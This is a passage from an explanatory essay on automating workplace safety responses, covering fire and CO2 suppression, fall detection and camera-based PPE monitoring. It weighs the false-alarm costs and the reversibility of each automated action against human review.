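Nobody seems to have shown that any of these schemes leads to fewer accidents or better decisions. Irons and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and found that their criteria produced plausible recommendations, but they did not test whether tasks went better when people followed the recommendations. MIT CISR interviewed executives about how their companies divide decisions between people and AI. Those interviews can't show what would have happened under a different division. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues have started to compare their protocol with past automation decisions but have no results yet. Ghanem lets each owner define "low" and "high" and presents the central claims as hypotheses.

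Singapore's framework has had the widest review. According to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026), the version published in May 2026 incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies and includes case studies from firms such as Google and Workday. It still lists the scope of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy as factors that affect risk. This suggests that companies find the factors usable, although companies that deploy AI agents also have an interest in rules they can tolerate.

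A site can test part of its classification with old records. Two teams could sort the responses to last year's alerts without knowing how each alert turned out, then compare the levels they assigned with each other and with the outcomes. A year of alerts would show how often the teams disagree and what the false alarms would have cost. The records would provide very little evidence about explosions, because a plant room may go decades without a serious leak. The site has to assess the valve by testing the detector, the relay and the spring.

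## Fire and fall detection

Automation meets little resistance in fire and fall detection because a miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm. An unreported fire can spread through a building, and an unconscious worker can die on a floor that nobody visits until morning. Under the cost threshold, even a weak alert can justify a response. Sounding an alarm or fetching a first-aider is safe to automate, but a fire alert can also trigger the release of a gas that kills anyone still in the room.

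### How detectors find a fire

Most sites have smoke detectors. A common type shines a light inside a small chamber and triggers when particles scatter the light onto a sensor. It can respond to a smouldering cable before flames appear, but also to dust, steam or exhaust fumes. Smoke has to reach the detector, which takes longer under a high ceiling. A heat detector responds when the air around it gets too hot or warms too quickly. Dust does not trigger it, but a fire has to grow considerably before it heats the air at the ceiling. A flame detector picks up the infrared or ultraviolet radiation from a flame. It can respond to burning fuel within seconds if nothing blocks its view, although welding may also trigger it.

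Cameras can detect smoke on the far side of a hall before it reaches the ceiling. They also show where the fire is more precisely than smoke and heat detectors can. The location matters in *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) because the team's laboratory at the University of Liverpool has mobile robots with flammable lithium batteries. Without the location of a fire, a control program might drive a robot into it.

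Their system points infrared cameras at chosen spots, such as a hotplate, and responds when the temperature passes a threshold. The team used 55 °C in its experiments but considers only temperatures above 400 °C abnormal for standard organic reactions. The lower setting can catch overheating equipment before it burns, but it also causes more false alarms. When a reading passes the threshold, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, suggests where to send the robots. The system then messages laboratory staff, who judge the situation for themselves.

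The system reached 97% in spotting hazards and 95% in choosing responses. The team tested it by replaying laboratory recordings in a simulation, which protected people and equipment but could not show how often the system would raise false alarms over months of ordinary work.

In *SafeGuard ASF* (2026), Nguyen Canh, Tran Viet and colleagues at Strike Robotics tested a camera model for a humanoid robot the company is developing to patrol factories without human workers. The model found 92.4% of the fires in the test data, and 96.2% of its fire detections were correct. For smoke, the figures were 89.1% and 91.8%.

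The 96.2% depends on how common fires were in the test data, so it does not give the false-alarm rate in a factory. If half the test images showed a fire, the model would have flagged about 3.6% of the harmless images. At that rate, a camera that checked one image a minute would produce about 50 false detections a day. Requiring the model to detect smoke in several consecutive images would remove some of these, but not those caused by a reflection that stays in place all afternoon.

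The company also reports that in 20 trials with simulated fires, the robot handled 92% successfully, 6% partly and 2% not at all. Each percentage should be a multiple of five if it is a simple count from 20 trials, and none of these are. The figures are therefore weak evidence for relying on the robot to handle a fire.

### False alarms in England

Older fire alarms also produce many false alarms. England's fire services attended 252,162 fire false alarms in 2025, according to the British housing ministry (MHCLG) in *Fire and rescue incident statistics, year ending December 2025* (2026). Alarms or fire-fighting equipment caused 169,153 of them, including cases where a person set off the equipment by accident. That was 6% fewer than the year before but 21% more than ten years earlier. Malicious calls accounted for only 5,707.

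The same services attended 40,350 building fires. Even if automatic alarms had reported all of them, only about 19% of automatic alarms would have been real. If automatic alarms had reported a quarter of the fires and people had reported the rest, the share would have been under 6%. The figures include homes, shops and hospitals as well as factories, so an industrial site cannot use them as its own false-alarm rate.

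Sending a crew to an alarm with a 6% chance of being a real fire is still worthwhile if an unattended fire costs more than about 17 times as much as a wasted journey, which seems likely for most building fires. But the public pays for the journeys, so a factory that counts only its own costs has little reason to prevent false alarms by cleaning dusty detectors.

### What a minute of delay costs

Engineers often approximate the early growth of a fire by assuming that its heat output rises with the square of time:

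Q = a × t²

The heat output of a growing fire rises with the square of the time since flames took hold, at a rate that depends on what is burning. Suppose a fire in stacked packaging reaches 1 megawatt, about the output of 500 electric kettles, after 150 seconds. After 300 seconds, it reaches 4 megawatts. The total heat it has given off rises with the cube of time.

| Time since flames took hold | Heat output | Total heat released |
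|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.16 MW | 3 MJ |
| 90 seconds | 0.36 MW | 11 MJ |
| 150 seconds | 1 MW | 50 MJ |
| 240 seconds | 2.56 MW | 205 MJ |
| 300 seconds | 4 MW | 400 MJ |

If a detector responds after 60 seconds and an operator takes three minutes to check the alert before sounding the alarm, the fire is by then 16 times as powerful as it was when the detector responded. If the alarm instead sounds automatically unless she cancels it within 30 seconds, the fire is a little more than twice as powerful.

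US federal workplace regulations (eCFR) similarly prohibit employers from delaying alarms or other devices triggered by a required fire detector for more than 30 seconds, unless the immediate safety of employees makes a longer delay necessary. This gives a person time for a quick veto but not for a three-minute check.

The formula describes fire growth only while there is enough fuel and air. It also leaves out the time before flames take hold, when a cable may smoulder for an hour. Detection is most valuable in that period, because someone may still be able to prevent the fire by switching off the power.

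The response plan for the Strike Robotics robot would give up part of that advantage. It divides a fire into early, growth, fully developed and decay stages. In the first two stages, the robot alerts the control centre, asks for the power to be cut and prepares the extinguishing system. If the stage numbers follow the order in which Nguyen Canh and colleagues list them, the robot activates suppression only once the fire is fully developed. The robot also scores severity by multiplying the share of the image the fire fills by the model's confidence, so the same fire scores lower from across the hall than from close up.

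### Sorting the responses

Detecting a fire can trigger actions with very different consequences. *Fixed Extinguishing Systems*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, lists several, including warning people before a discharge, releasing the extinguishing agent, shutting down ventilation or machinery, and calling emergency responders.

| Action | If there is no fire | How hard it is to undo | Suitable level |
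|---|---|---|---|
| Local alarm | People look up from their work | Seconds | Act alone |
| Evacuation | Lost work, and rarely an injury | An hour, but an injury may last | Act alone if a second detector agrees, otherwise after a short veto |
| Ventilation shutdown | Stale air, or a build-up of vapour | Minutes, unless the vapour ignites or poisons someone | Act alone only where the fans do not remove dangerous vapour |
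| Sprinklers | Wet stock and machinery | Days of drying, and some permanent damage | Act alone, through heat at each sprinkler head |
| Carbon dioxide flooding | Death of anyone in the room | Impossible | Act alone only behind a warning, a delay and a lock-off |

Ventilation is easy to misclassify as reversible because restarting a fan takes seconds. Fans can feed air to a fire, spread smoke and carry away an extinguishing gas, so the usual response to a fire is to stop them. But in the boiler room with the gas leak, the right action was to start the fan. A camera model that mistakes a plume of vapour for smoke could stop the fan when ventilation is needed. A site that handles solvents should confirm the type of hazard with a gas detector before letting the software change the ventilation.

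In an ordinary sprinkler system, heat breaks or melts a part in an individual sprinkler head, and only that head releases water. Steam that sets off a smoke detector does not release water. The system needs no software or human approval, and it limits water damage to the area near the heat. If a camera controlled a valve that opened every head at once, one false detection would cause a flood, so that design would need much stronger evidence of fire than an ordinary head does.

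### Carbon dioxide in an occupied room

Carbon dioxide is useful where water would ruin equipment or conduct electricity. It puts out a fire mainly by absorbing heat, and it leaves no residue. The US Environmental Protection Agency's report *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant* gives 34% as the minimum design concentration for total flooding, in which a system fills the whole room with gas. At concentrations above 17%, a person can lose consciousness and die within a minute of the first breath.

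The report covers 62 incidents, mostly from 1975 to the late 1990s, that killed 119 people and injured 152. It leaves out discharges that hurt nobody, and fire records often do not separate deaths caused by the gas from deaths caused by the fire, so these numbers can't give the risk per discharge. One aluminium company alone had about 600 discharges a year, though many of them presumably targeted a single machine instead of filling a room.

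Most of the reported incidents happened during maintenance on or near the system, and the report's table of causes lists only three as false alarms. At the Murray Ohio Manufacturing Company, workers doing an installation job set off a nearby detector, which released the gas. On the USS Sumter, sailors working on the system had skipped three of the four preliminary steps. EPA (2015) also lists a 1987 incident in which a sailor repairing an overhead light lost his footing and stepped on the activation valve, and one person died. A better fire detector might have prevented the release at Murray Ohio, but not the two on navy ships.

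The danger continued after the period the report covers. WorkBoat, a maritime trade magazine, describes a US Coast Guard alert about two accidental releases that endangered crews and Coast Guard inspectors. The alert warns that even routine testing and maintenance can put people at risk.

#### A manual release in a locked vault

OSHA's *Total Flooding Carbon Dioxide (CO2) Fire Extinguishing System* describes a death that human control did not prevent. An employee of a securities firm was working late in a vault when security staff closed and locked it at 7:10 pm. A guard had looked through a small window but apparently did not see the employee, who then seems to have tried the telephone without success. At about 7:35, the employee pulled a fire alarm inside the vault, which immediately sounded and released the carbon dioxide.

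The firm designed the system so that pulling the handle with the door open sounded the alarm but did not release the gas until the door closed. The employee was supposed to pull the handle, leave and shut the door. The firm assumed that a closed door meant an empty room, but that night someone was still inside after the door closed. The handle also had no label saying that it would release a lethal gas.

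So the employee did not know what action they were choosing. OSHA found that the employer had failed to provide the required warning before discharge, and it recommends a circuit that disables the handle when the door is already closed. A second approval button beside the handle would not have given the employee any more information about the gas.

#### Confirmation, warning and lock-off

Engineers can reduce false discharges by requiring two detectors to respond. The first sounds the alarm, and the second starts the countdown to the discharge. If each detector gives two ten-minute false alarms a year and these are unrelated, both detectors will be in false alarm at the same time about once in 6,600 years. But if one in twenty false alarms has a cause that affects both detectors, such as welding smoke, the system will start a false discharge about once in ten years. A smoke detector and a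 flame detector may share fewer causes of false alarms than two smoke detectors do.

Requiring two detectors to agree also delays the release and, as at the gas valve, leads to more misses. US rules require at least one manual station for fixed systems required by a workplace standard, so people can still release the gas if the second detector fails. The vault case shows why that station needs a clear label and the right interlock.

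The warning before the gas is released has to last long enough for the slowest person to leave. According to EPA, noise, poor visibility and the effects of the gas make escape particularly difficult once the discharge begins. EPA describes US Coast Guard rules that require a delay of at least 20 seconds on larger shipboard systems. That is too short if someone needs 45 seconds to climb out of a pit.

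This delay also lets the fire grow. In the packaging fire, suppose one detector responds after 60 seconds and the second after 80. With a 30-second warning, the gas starts flowing at 110 seconds, when the heat output has more than tripled from 0.16 to 0.54 megawatts but is still about half the output at 150 seconds. Shortening the warning would keep the fire smaller but could cause a death.

Neither measure protects a technician who bumps into a valve. For that, the site needs a lock-off, which is a valve or switch that prevents a discharge while people work in the room. A mechanical valve in the pipe is safer because a fault in the control panel cannot open it. EPA (2015) records an accidental discharge at the Surry nuclear plant in 1986 after water from a broken pipe damaged the control panels. Four people died in the associated fire, though it is unclear whether the gas contributed.

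While the lock-off valve is closed, the room has no automatic gas protection, so someone has to watch for fire and reopen the valve when the work is done. A technician can leave the valve closed over a weekend, just as the fire pumps on Piper Alpha were left on manual even when no diver was near the intakes. A signal in the control room whenever the valve is closed makes that mistake easier to notice.

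#### Why land and sea rules differed

US land rules and the international shipping rules described by EPA had opposite requirements for releasing the gas automatically. The eCFR requires total flooding systems that could endanger employees to have an approved detector that releases the gas automatically and a warning that gives people time to leave. It exempts areas that nobody can enter during or after the discharge. In the 1990s, the shipping rules prohibited automatic release except in systems aimed at a particular piece of equipment.

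A ship's engine room can be hard to leave. The typical one in the report is about 7,000 cubic metres, compared with 1,000 to 1,500 for an automatically protected Japanese parking tower. A ship's officer can try to account for the crew before releasing the gas. This may explain why the rules differ, although EPA does not give this reason.

The accident record does not show that manual release is safer. Of the report's 62 incidents, 24 were at sea, which EPA considers disproportionate. It points to crew members who did not know their ship's system, exposed control cables and maritime rules with less detail on protecting people. In Germany, most systems released the gas automatically, even in occupied spaces, yet a thorough search found only one reported accident unrelated to a fire. Certified specialists installed the German systems, and an independent body had to approve them. Nobody can calculate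 comparable accident rates without knowing how many systems each country and fleet had, but the German experience suggests that inspection and training matter more than whether release is manual or automatic.

For a small switchgear room that is normally empty, automatic release is defensible if two detectors must both detect a fire, the warning lasts long enough for someone to leave by the longest route, and everyone who enters closes the lock-off. An operator in a distant control room could add little, since she does not know whether the room is empty either. For a workshop occupied all day, water or a less dangerous gas is a better choice. Normally occupied car parks in Japan generally use one of these, according to the EPA.

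A camera could extend the countdown if it detects someone inside, but it should not be able to shorten the countdown when the room looks empty, because a person may be lying behind a cabinet.

### Adding a camera or replacing a detector

A camera that can only add alarms is easy to justify, provided false alarms stay rare enough for people to respond. As with the two sensors at the gas valve, a camera and a smoke detector that can each sound the alarm miss fewer fires together than either does alone. If the site removes the smoke detector, it misses every fire the camera misses. The Strike Robotics model missed 7.6% of the fires in its test data.

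Replacement also removes safeguards that a test score does not measure. Where US workplace rules require fire detection, the equipment must be approved for its intended purpose, and a trained person must service and test it (eCFR). Alarm circuits that can monitor themselves must report faults to assigned staff. A camera with a dirty lens may keep sending images without any fault signal, and a burnt network cable may also go unreported unless something else checks that the camera is still connected. A model update may suddenly change what the system detects.

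A model could in principle meet such requirements, but a high score on stored images does not show that it does. The most important fire to detect may be one that fills the hall with smoke and cuts the lights, and Nguyen Canh and colleagues attribute most of their failures to hidden fires and extreme lighting. The old detectors should stay connected to the alarm until someone has tested the model under those conditions and obtained the necessary approval.

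### Finding a fallen worker

Falls from height are among the leading causes of fatal workplace accidents worldwide, according to Fan and Authried's *Making safety tech work*. They examined more than 19,000 patented technologies for this risk and found a shift from equipment such as scaffolds and ladders towards digital devices.

A wearable detector usually contains an accelerometer, a sensor that measures changes in motion. A typical fall produces a moment of near-weightlessness, a sharp impact and then little movement. Some devices also measure air pressure to estimate how far the wearer has dropped. Wearables work in the dark and behind walls, but only if workers put them on and charge them. With a camera, workers don't have to wear anything. Its software checks for a body that drops suddenly or stays on the floor, but it fails when a pallet blocks the camera's view of the person.

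Researchers usually have to test fall detectors on staged falls, so a detector can find nearly every fall in testing and still miss many real ones. A volunteer expects the fall and drops onto a mat in clear view of the camera. A worker may slide down a ladder, hit a railing on the way down or sink slowly to the floor after a heart attack. A worker caught by a safety harness may need urgent rescue but hangs upright, without the posture or impact of a typical fall.

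Ordinary work also causes false alarms, for example when a fitter kneels beside a pump, a driver jumps down from a lorry, or someone throws a wearable into a locker at the end of a shift. A test made up mostly of falls includes few such events, but a factory produces hundreds of thousands a year. As with detecting intruders at the press, a low false-alarm rate per event can still mean that almost every alert is false.

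What a detection system flags depends heavily on how it defines an accident. At the Liverpool laboratory, Munguia-Galeano and colleagues tested several sets of questions for the vision-language model to answer about a person in an image. One set asked only whether the person was prone. Another asked what the person was doing and treated answers such as "kneeling", "sitting" and "bending" as signs of a possible accident. This broader rule may catch an injured chemist propped against a cabinet, but it would also flag a healthy one looking into a low cupboard. Some answers were also not in the required yes-or-no format.

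When the system reports a possible accident, it messages other laboratory users and asks the model where the robots should go to keep the way clear. The message can include a map with an anonymous figure marking the person's location, so helpers can find them without receiving a picture of the accident. A false message means only a short walk for a colleague, but the software would be unusable if it called an ambulance whenever it mistook a kneeling chemist for a fallen one.

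### How long to wait for an answer

A device can avoid many false calls by first checking with the worker. When it detects a possible fall, it vibrates or sounds a prompt, waits for a set time, and calls for help unless the worker cancels. Some consumer watches and phones use this sequence to call the public emergency number. This is a human veto held by the person the call is meant to help. Requiring that person's approval instead would make no sense, because an unconscious worker cannot give it.

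The length of the cancellation period determines how many false calls go out and how long an injured worker waits. Suppose a site has 1,000 false detections a year and one fall in which the worker cannot answer. A false call to the site's first-aider counts as a loss of 100, and each second of delay after the real fall counts as a loss of 500 because the worker's injuries may get worse. The table also uses an invented estimate of how quickly workers cancel.

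| Waiting time | False alerts cancelled | False calls a year | Cost of false calls | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50% | 500 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 55,000 |
| 20 seconds | 80% | 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 30 seconds | 90% | 100 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| 60 seconds | 97% | 30 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 33,000 |
| 120 seconds | 98% | 20 | 2,000 | 60,000 | 62,000 |

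Of these options, waiting 30 seconds does the least harm overall. Most people who are going to cancel do so quickly, so a longer wait adds little benefit while the harm from delay keeps growing. The last few workers who would cancel may never notice the prompt because they are using a drill or have left the device on a bench.

The answer changes if the device calls an ambulance and a false call costs 1,000. The total is then 115,000 at 30 seconds and 60,000 at 60 seconds, so the longer period is better. The site can use both periods by alerting the first-aider after 30 seconds and the ambulance after 60, unless someone cancels the alarm before then. This works only if a first-aider is on site. For a person working alone at night, the device may have to call an outside service straight away.

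In 2025, England's fire services attended 10,778 calls to non-fire emergencies that turned out to be false alarms, 88% more than ten years earlier, according to MHCLG. The statistics do not separate out calls made by devices, so it is unclear whether fall detection contributed to the increase.

A worker with a broken leg can press a button to call for help immediately, so the full delay before a fall detector makes the call affects only people who cannot respond, and they may have the least time to spare. A worker may also get up, cancel the call out of embarrassment and collapse five minutes later with a head injury. A device can keep measuring movement after a cancellation and prompt again if the wearer stops moving. That would cause some additional false prompts, but each would take only a few seconds of the wearer's attention.

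Calling for help after a fall is easy to automate because the first-aider can assess the worker before acting. Physical responses to a fall need the same scrutiny as those to a fire. Stopping nearby forklifts protects someone on the floor, and drivers can restart them within a minute. Automatically lowering a worker hanging in a harness might put him onto a moving conveyor, so a rescuer who can see what is underneath should make that decision.

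## Monitoring protective equipment

A missing helmet mainly endangers the person who should be wearing it, whereas a fire threatens everyone in a building. A camera that detects the missing helmet also produces evidence that the worker broke a rule. The site can use the detection to remind or discipline the worker.

### How a camera checks for a helmet

*Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (Sriram, Mokaria and Singh, 2026) describes a system for building sites. An object detector draws boxes around the people and equipment it recognises in the video. The software then assigns each helmet to the worker whose box contains the helmet's centre. It follows each worker for a set period and flags a possible violation unless it has found a helmet, a vest and gloves by the end. A vision-language model checks the result.

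Most sites need different rules for different areas. The software vendor iFactory's *AI Vision for Workplace Safety Monitoring and PPE Detection* gives the examples of goggles in a welding area and a helmet near a crane. Rules that depend on the task are harder to apply, because a worker may need goggles to grind a part but not to measure it at the same bench.

The software reports a glove as missing when it doesn't detect one, so it can raise a false alarm about a worker whose gloved hand is in a pocket. Suppose a system detects 95% of the helmets, vests and gloves that people are wearing, and its errors are independent. If it judged each person from a single image, it would flag about 14% of fully equipped workers. Watching for longer reduces these false alarms, unless a box hides the worker's hands the whole time. The final check by Sriram and colleagues can mark an item as "unclear" instead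 of absent, which avoids some false alarms if the site takes no action on unclear items.

Other shortcuts make the system miss breaches. In one test at the Liverpool laboratory, Munguia-Galeano and colleagues asked a model what a person was wearing and counted a lab coat as present if the answer contained the word "white", so a white T-shirt could be counted as a lab coat. *Vision-enabled detection of safety helmet compliance in construction zones* (2026) combines face recognition with helmet recognition, so a bare-headed worker who faces away from the camera may go unnoticed.

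### What the accuracy figures mean

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real breaches that the system detects. If 10 workers are not wearing helmets and the system flags 12 people, 8 of them correctly, its precision is 67% and its recall is 80%.

Researchers often also publish mean average precision (mAP). Average precision combines precision and recall at different confidence thresholds into one number for each type of object, and mAP is the mean over all types, so a good mAP can hide a poor result for one type, such as gloves. A detection counts as correct only if the software's box overlaps enough with a box that a person drew around the same object. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset of images of mobility aids, uses an overlap of 50% for one version of the measure and 75% for a stricter one.

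Mohy, Bassioni and colleagues (2025) report a precision of 0.89 for a model that detects construction hazards, including missing PPE, but a strict mAP of only 0.45. The strict measure also penalises boxes that fit loosely, so the lower score doesn't mean the model misses half the helmets. A loose box around a helmet does no harm when the system is used for reminders at a gate.

Plain "accuracy" can be even less informative. In *Computer Vision for Cement Plant Safety*, the vendor iFactory claims 96% accuracy for helmets. If 98% of workers wear one, a program that always output "helmet" would be 98% accurate but would never detect a missing helmet.

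### Distance, light and hidden equipment

Small items are hard to detect from far away. If a camera image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 20 metres of a hall, a helmet is about 27 pixels wide and a pair of goggles about 15. *PMMA* classes anything up to 32 by 32 pixels as small. If the same camera covers only a two-metre gate, the goggles are about 150 pixels wide.

*ItemCompass* (2026), a study of a wearable camera that helps people find things at home, measured recall for objects such as keys and earphones at different distances. Recall fell from 53.3% at 1.5 metres to 6.7% at 3 metres. These figures do not apply directly to PPE, but earplugs are about as small as earphones, so a hall camera is unlikely to find them reliably.

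Older cameras make PPE detection less reliable. *Using Computer Vision as a Risk Mitigation Tool*, a 2022 report from the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, warns that grainy images greatly reduce software's ability to identify PPE. Sriram and colleagues report that detection in earlier studies became less accurate when the light changed, when something hid part of the equipment and when workers stood close together. Better models recover some of the lost accuracy. In one example in *Enhanced PEC-YOLO for Detecting Improper Safety Gear Wearing Among Power Line Workers* (2025), the score for a safety belt rose from 0.49 to 0.87 after changes to the model, but the example is a single image and does not show how often such improvements occur on power lines.

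### Results from a working mine

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MonitorVLM-v2*, tested their own system in an underground mine. It checks short video clips against 35 safety rules, not all of which concern PPE. On test clips from the mine's cameras, it achieved a precision of 87.9% and a recall of 74.7%. Together with the published accuracy of 69.8%, these percentages imply the following counts:

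| | Clips | Correct result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a violation | 732 | 547 | 185 missed or assigned to the wrong rule |
| Without a violation | 130 | 55 | 75 flagged |

The system flagged 58% of the clips that contained no violation. Its precision was still high because 85% of the test clips did contain one. If only one clip in ten contained a violation, about 13% of the alerts would be correct. The harmless clips in the test may have been unusually difficult, in which case the system would do better on ordinary footage.

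The team then ran the system on ten cameras for four months, with people confirming its findings. It led to 89 confirmed violations, compared with 32 from the mine's routine inspections. The cameras ran 24 hours a day and the inspectors worked 18, so the system found about twice as many per hour. This is evidence that cameras can find violations that inspectors overlook, although the number that both missed is unknown.

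### Six responses to a missing helmet

Suppose the software reports that a worker at a gate has no helmet. The site could respond in any of these ways:

| Action | If the worker was wearing a helmet | How hard it is to undo | Suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light or spoken reminder | A moment's annoyance | It ends by itself | Act alone |
| Anonymous count | A slightly wrong statistic | Someone corrects the figure | Act alone |
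| Message to a supervisor | A needless walk and perhaps an unfair suspicion | A short conversation, though the suspicion may last | Act alone, without a name |
| Refused gate | A late start and perhaps lost pay | A minute, if someone nearby can open the gate | Act alone for people entering, never for people leaving |
| Named record | False evidence against the worker | Difficult once others have read or copied it | Only after a person has checked it and heard the worker |
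| Sanction | Lost pay, or even a lost job | An appeal may restore the pay but not the worker's reputation | Inform only |

As at the press, the same detection can lead to very different consequences. A reminder can get a worker to put on a helmet within seconds. A sanction next week may deter later breaches, but it cannot prevent an injury today. Since the least harmful response gives much of the immediate protection, there is little reason to automate harsher responses.

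Munguia-Galeano and colleagues built a reminder of this kind. When their system detects a person without a lab coat, a loudspeaker plays a message such as "Your life matters, always wear PPE!" and the software tries to keep the mobile robots away. The messages stop once the system detects a coat. The team attributes missing PPE mainly to mental load and overfamiliarity. A reminder suits both causes, but it will do less for a worker who left his gloves off because they don't fit.

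An anonymous count can reveal that kind of problem. In an article from SHRM, an association for human resources managers, a speaker named Ischer gives the example of a count showing that people in one warehouse or on one shift use PPE only half the time. The firm can then ask why. But a count for a night shift of three people is hardly anonymous. A low count may also come from glare on the lens, so someone should compare a sample of the images with the count before drawing conclusions about the shift.

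### From a reminder to a record

Suppose each worker at a site passes a camera ten times a day for 220 working days, always wearing a helmet. If the software wrongly flags 0.1% of passes, each worker gets an average of 2.2 false alerts a year. These alerts matter little if they only remind workers to wear a helmet. But if the system records them under workers' names and the errors are random, about 89% of workers will have at least one false entry after a year. If three entries lead to a warning, about 38% of these compliant workers will get one.

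Many products create the record automatically. iFactory's system captures the time, place and an image of each violation, and can generate a documented work order when connected to the plant's maintenance software. In *An ethical approach* (Yönet, 2025), the vendor Intenseye argues for leaving decisions to safety professionals, but it also documents every alert to create an audit trail. A manager may therefore decide on the sanction, while the system collects the evidence for it without anyone's approval.

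The record may also name the wrong person. Sriram and colleagues note that similar vests and helmets make workers harder to tell apart, and their system has to recognise workers again after they leave the camera's view. If it confuses two workers, it records a correctly detected violation against the wrong one. The system processes video after the shift, so it can produce reports but cannot remind workers to wear their equipment during the shift.

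A lasting record turns a reversible action into one that is hard to undo. A manager can delete a false entry, but a colleague may remember it when the worker is next considered for promotion, and after an accident an insurer may cite it as proof that the worker was careless. The simplest protection is a reminder system that stores no images or names. But footage that could incriminate a worker might also clear them. A site could instead keep images for a few days, give the worker access to them, and delete them automatically unless there has been an accident.

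### Whether monitoring changes behaviour or injuries

The National Safety Council concluded in a 2022 report that the technology is ready to reduce the risk of workplace injury. Its researchers reviewed published studies, case studies and vendors but did not run an injury trial. The programme behind the report aims to eliminate workplace deaths through technology and is supported by a grant from the McElhattan Foundation.

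The same programme later ran a pilot at Service Center Metals, an aluminium company in Virginia, and described it in the National Safety Council's *Safety Innovation Challenge*. Cameras checked the airbags that cushion falls from trucks during loading. When the software found a missing or badly inflated airbag while a truck was in the bay, it alerted supervisors so they could stop work. The share of time that airbags were properly inflated rose from an estimated 25% to regularly over 90%.

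That is a large change, but the pilot had no comparison group, and the starting figure was an estimate. The company and the camera software vendor, Matroid, both received money to cover their expenses. The company was also building two plants and enlarging its IT team, although neither seems likely to have improved airbag inflation. A more important limit is that an airbag alert concerns equipment, and workers may respond differently to an alert about themselves.

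The injury evidence is much weaker. The trade magazine Risk & Insurance reports testimony by a witness named Martin that the pilot reduced near misses to zero. The pilot's table lists three near misses in January, two in February and none from March to May. It also lists no first-aid cases in January, two in February, three in March and none after that. These counts are too small to show that the cameras reduced near misses, just as the rise in first-aid cases through March would not have shown that they made injuries more common.

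A single site will usually have too few injuries to show whether reminders reduce them. According to the National Safety Council, American workplaces had 2.7 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2020, or about five a year at a site with 200 people. PPE could have prevented only some of them, so a fall from five to three may well be chance. A better study would turn on reminders at some gates and use the cameras at others only to count helmets, then compare helmet use and, over many sites, injuries. People who don't know which gates had reminders should check the images, because workers may simply learn where the cameras point.

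*Vision-enabled detection of safety helmet compliance in construction zones* also recommends combining cameras with enforcement, education and incentives. Monitoring could even make behaviour worse. *Implementing AI as a Safety Program Ally in Manufacturing Settings*, an article in National Law Review, warns that basic safety practices can slip if employees assume the system will catch every mistake. Safety professionals share this concern. In a survey of 1,053 people by the National Safety Council (2026) and the software vendor Wolters Kluwer Enablon, 65% named overreliance as a key risk of AI. These are opinions, not measurements of what workers do, but a system that misses a quarter of violations could not reliably replace workers' own helmet checks.

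### What workers object to

Workers worry that the cameras will lead to punishment for any breach of the rules, according to the National Safety Council's 2022 report. It recommends that firms agree with employees on how the system may be used, be open at every stage, and use software that hides people's identities. Some of the vendors it reviewed also offered facial recognition, so a firm can buy a much more intrusive system than it needs to remind workers to wear protective equipment.

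Some evidence suggests that hiding identities need not ruin detection. *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection* (2026) compared several ways of disguising video. Recall stayed at 85.2% when the researchers reduced the images to outlines, turned them into cartoons or pixelated them, but blurring lowered both recall and precision. The task was to detect people under hanging loads. People are much larger than goggles, and pixelation coarse enough to hide a face would probably hide goggles as well. Even in disguised video, a supervisor with a shift roster may recognise a worker from the time and the workstation.

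Another objection is that the system may make more mistakes about some workers than others. A model trained mostly on short-haired men in white helmets might fail more often on a woman with long hair or a Sikh worker in a turban. An overall score can't reveal this. If the false-alarm rate in the invented example were 0.5% for one group instead of 0.1%, its members would average 11 false entries a year instead of 2.2. Differences between workplaces are easier to predict. Poor light makes detection less accurate, so the night shift may get more false alarms. Yönet writes that Intenseye regularly checks its system for bias, but gives no results. A site can run its own test by asking volunteers from each group and shift to pass the camera with and without equipment, then comparing the errors.

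Loss of trust is harder to measure. Surveys suggest that workers are generally open to safety technology. In a National Safety Council survey of 1,000 workers, 83% were willing to try it, according to Safety+Health. In a survey of 500 workers by the software vendor Sphera (2026), 83% were interested in an AI assistant for safety tasks. But workers can choose when to consult an assistant, and willingness to try one does not imply consent to a camera that stores names. At Service Center Metals, 77% of 188 respondents supported computer vision at work, though some commented that they worried the firm would use it to track or replace them.

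The usual answer to these worries is to consult workers. Stanley (2026), in *Emerging Workplace Safety Technologies to Watch in 2026*, writes that tools often fail when firms introduce them without involving workers, but she gives no figures. In the airbag pilot, managers told workers where the cameras were and what they were for. Reports of unsafe conditions on the docks rose from 22 in January to 110 in May, which the safety manager attributed to people having more time for other hazards. That would be a good sign, since fear of punishment would probably have reduced reporting. The pilot can't separate the effect of openness from that of the cameras, and only six workers answered the survey at the end.

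### Fogged goggles

Suppose a worker is cleaning a tank with a caustic liquid when steam fogs his goggles. A forklift is reversing behind him, and he can no longer see it. He pulls the goggles off, and the camera correctly detects that his eyes are unprotected.

When a worker takes off fogged goggles, the chance that he has broken the goggles rule is close to 100%, but he is much less likely to deserve a reprimand. A sanction is justified only if misconduct is probable enough, but the software estimates just the probability that goggles are missing, so more accurate detection would not help. A manager who checks the image before approving a record may also mistake missing goggles for misconduct, because the picture shows a bare face and not the fog that was on the lens a moment earlier.

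The reminder needs careful wording. If a worker has taken off his goggles because he can't see through them, "Put your goggles on" would be bad advice while the forklift is still moving. "Eyes unprotected, stop and step back" protects him from the liquid without obstructing his view. The message should also work for a worker who forgot his goggles, since the software can't tell the two cases apart. If a worker has to leave through a gate to clean his goggles, the gate must let him out.

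The anonymous count is the most useful response in the long term. If people take off their goggles 40 times a week at this tank and twice a week elsewhere, the site probably needs better ventilation, anti-fog goggles or a separate route for forklifts. Recording the same events by name would make them look like a discipline problem.

A supervisor might still find that the worker could have turned off the spray before removing his goggles. She can learn that by asking him the same day, while he remembers where the forklift was. If he first hears of the record three months later, they may not be able to work out what happened.

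## Access to restricted zones and machine stops

A person who walks into the path of a robot arm may be injured within a second, before anyone could check an alert, whereas a reminder about goggles can come a few seconds late with little harm.

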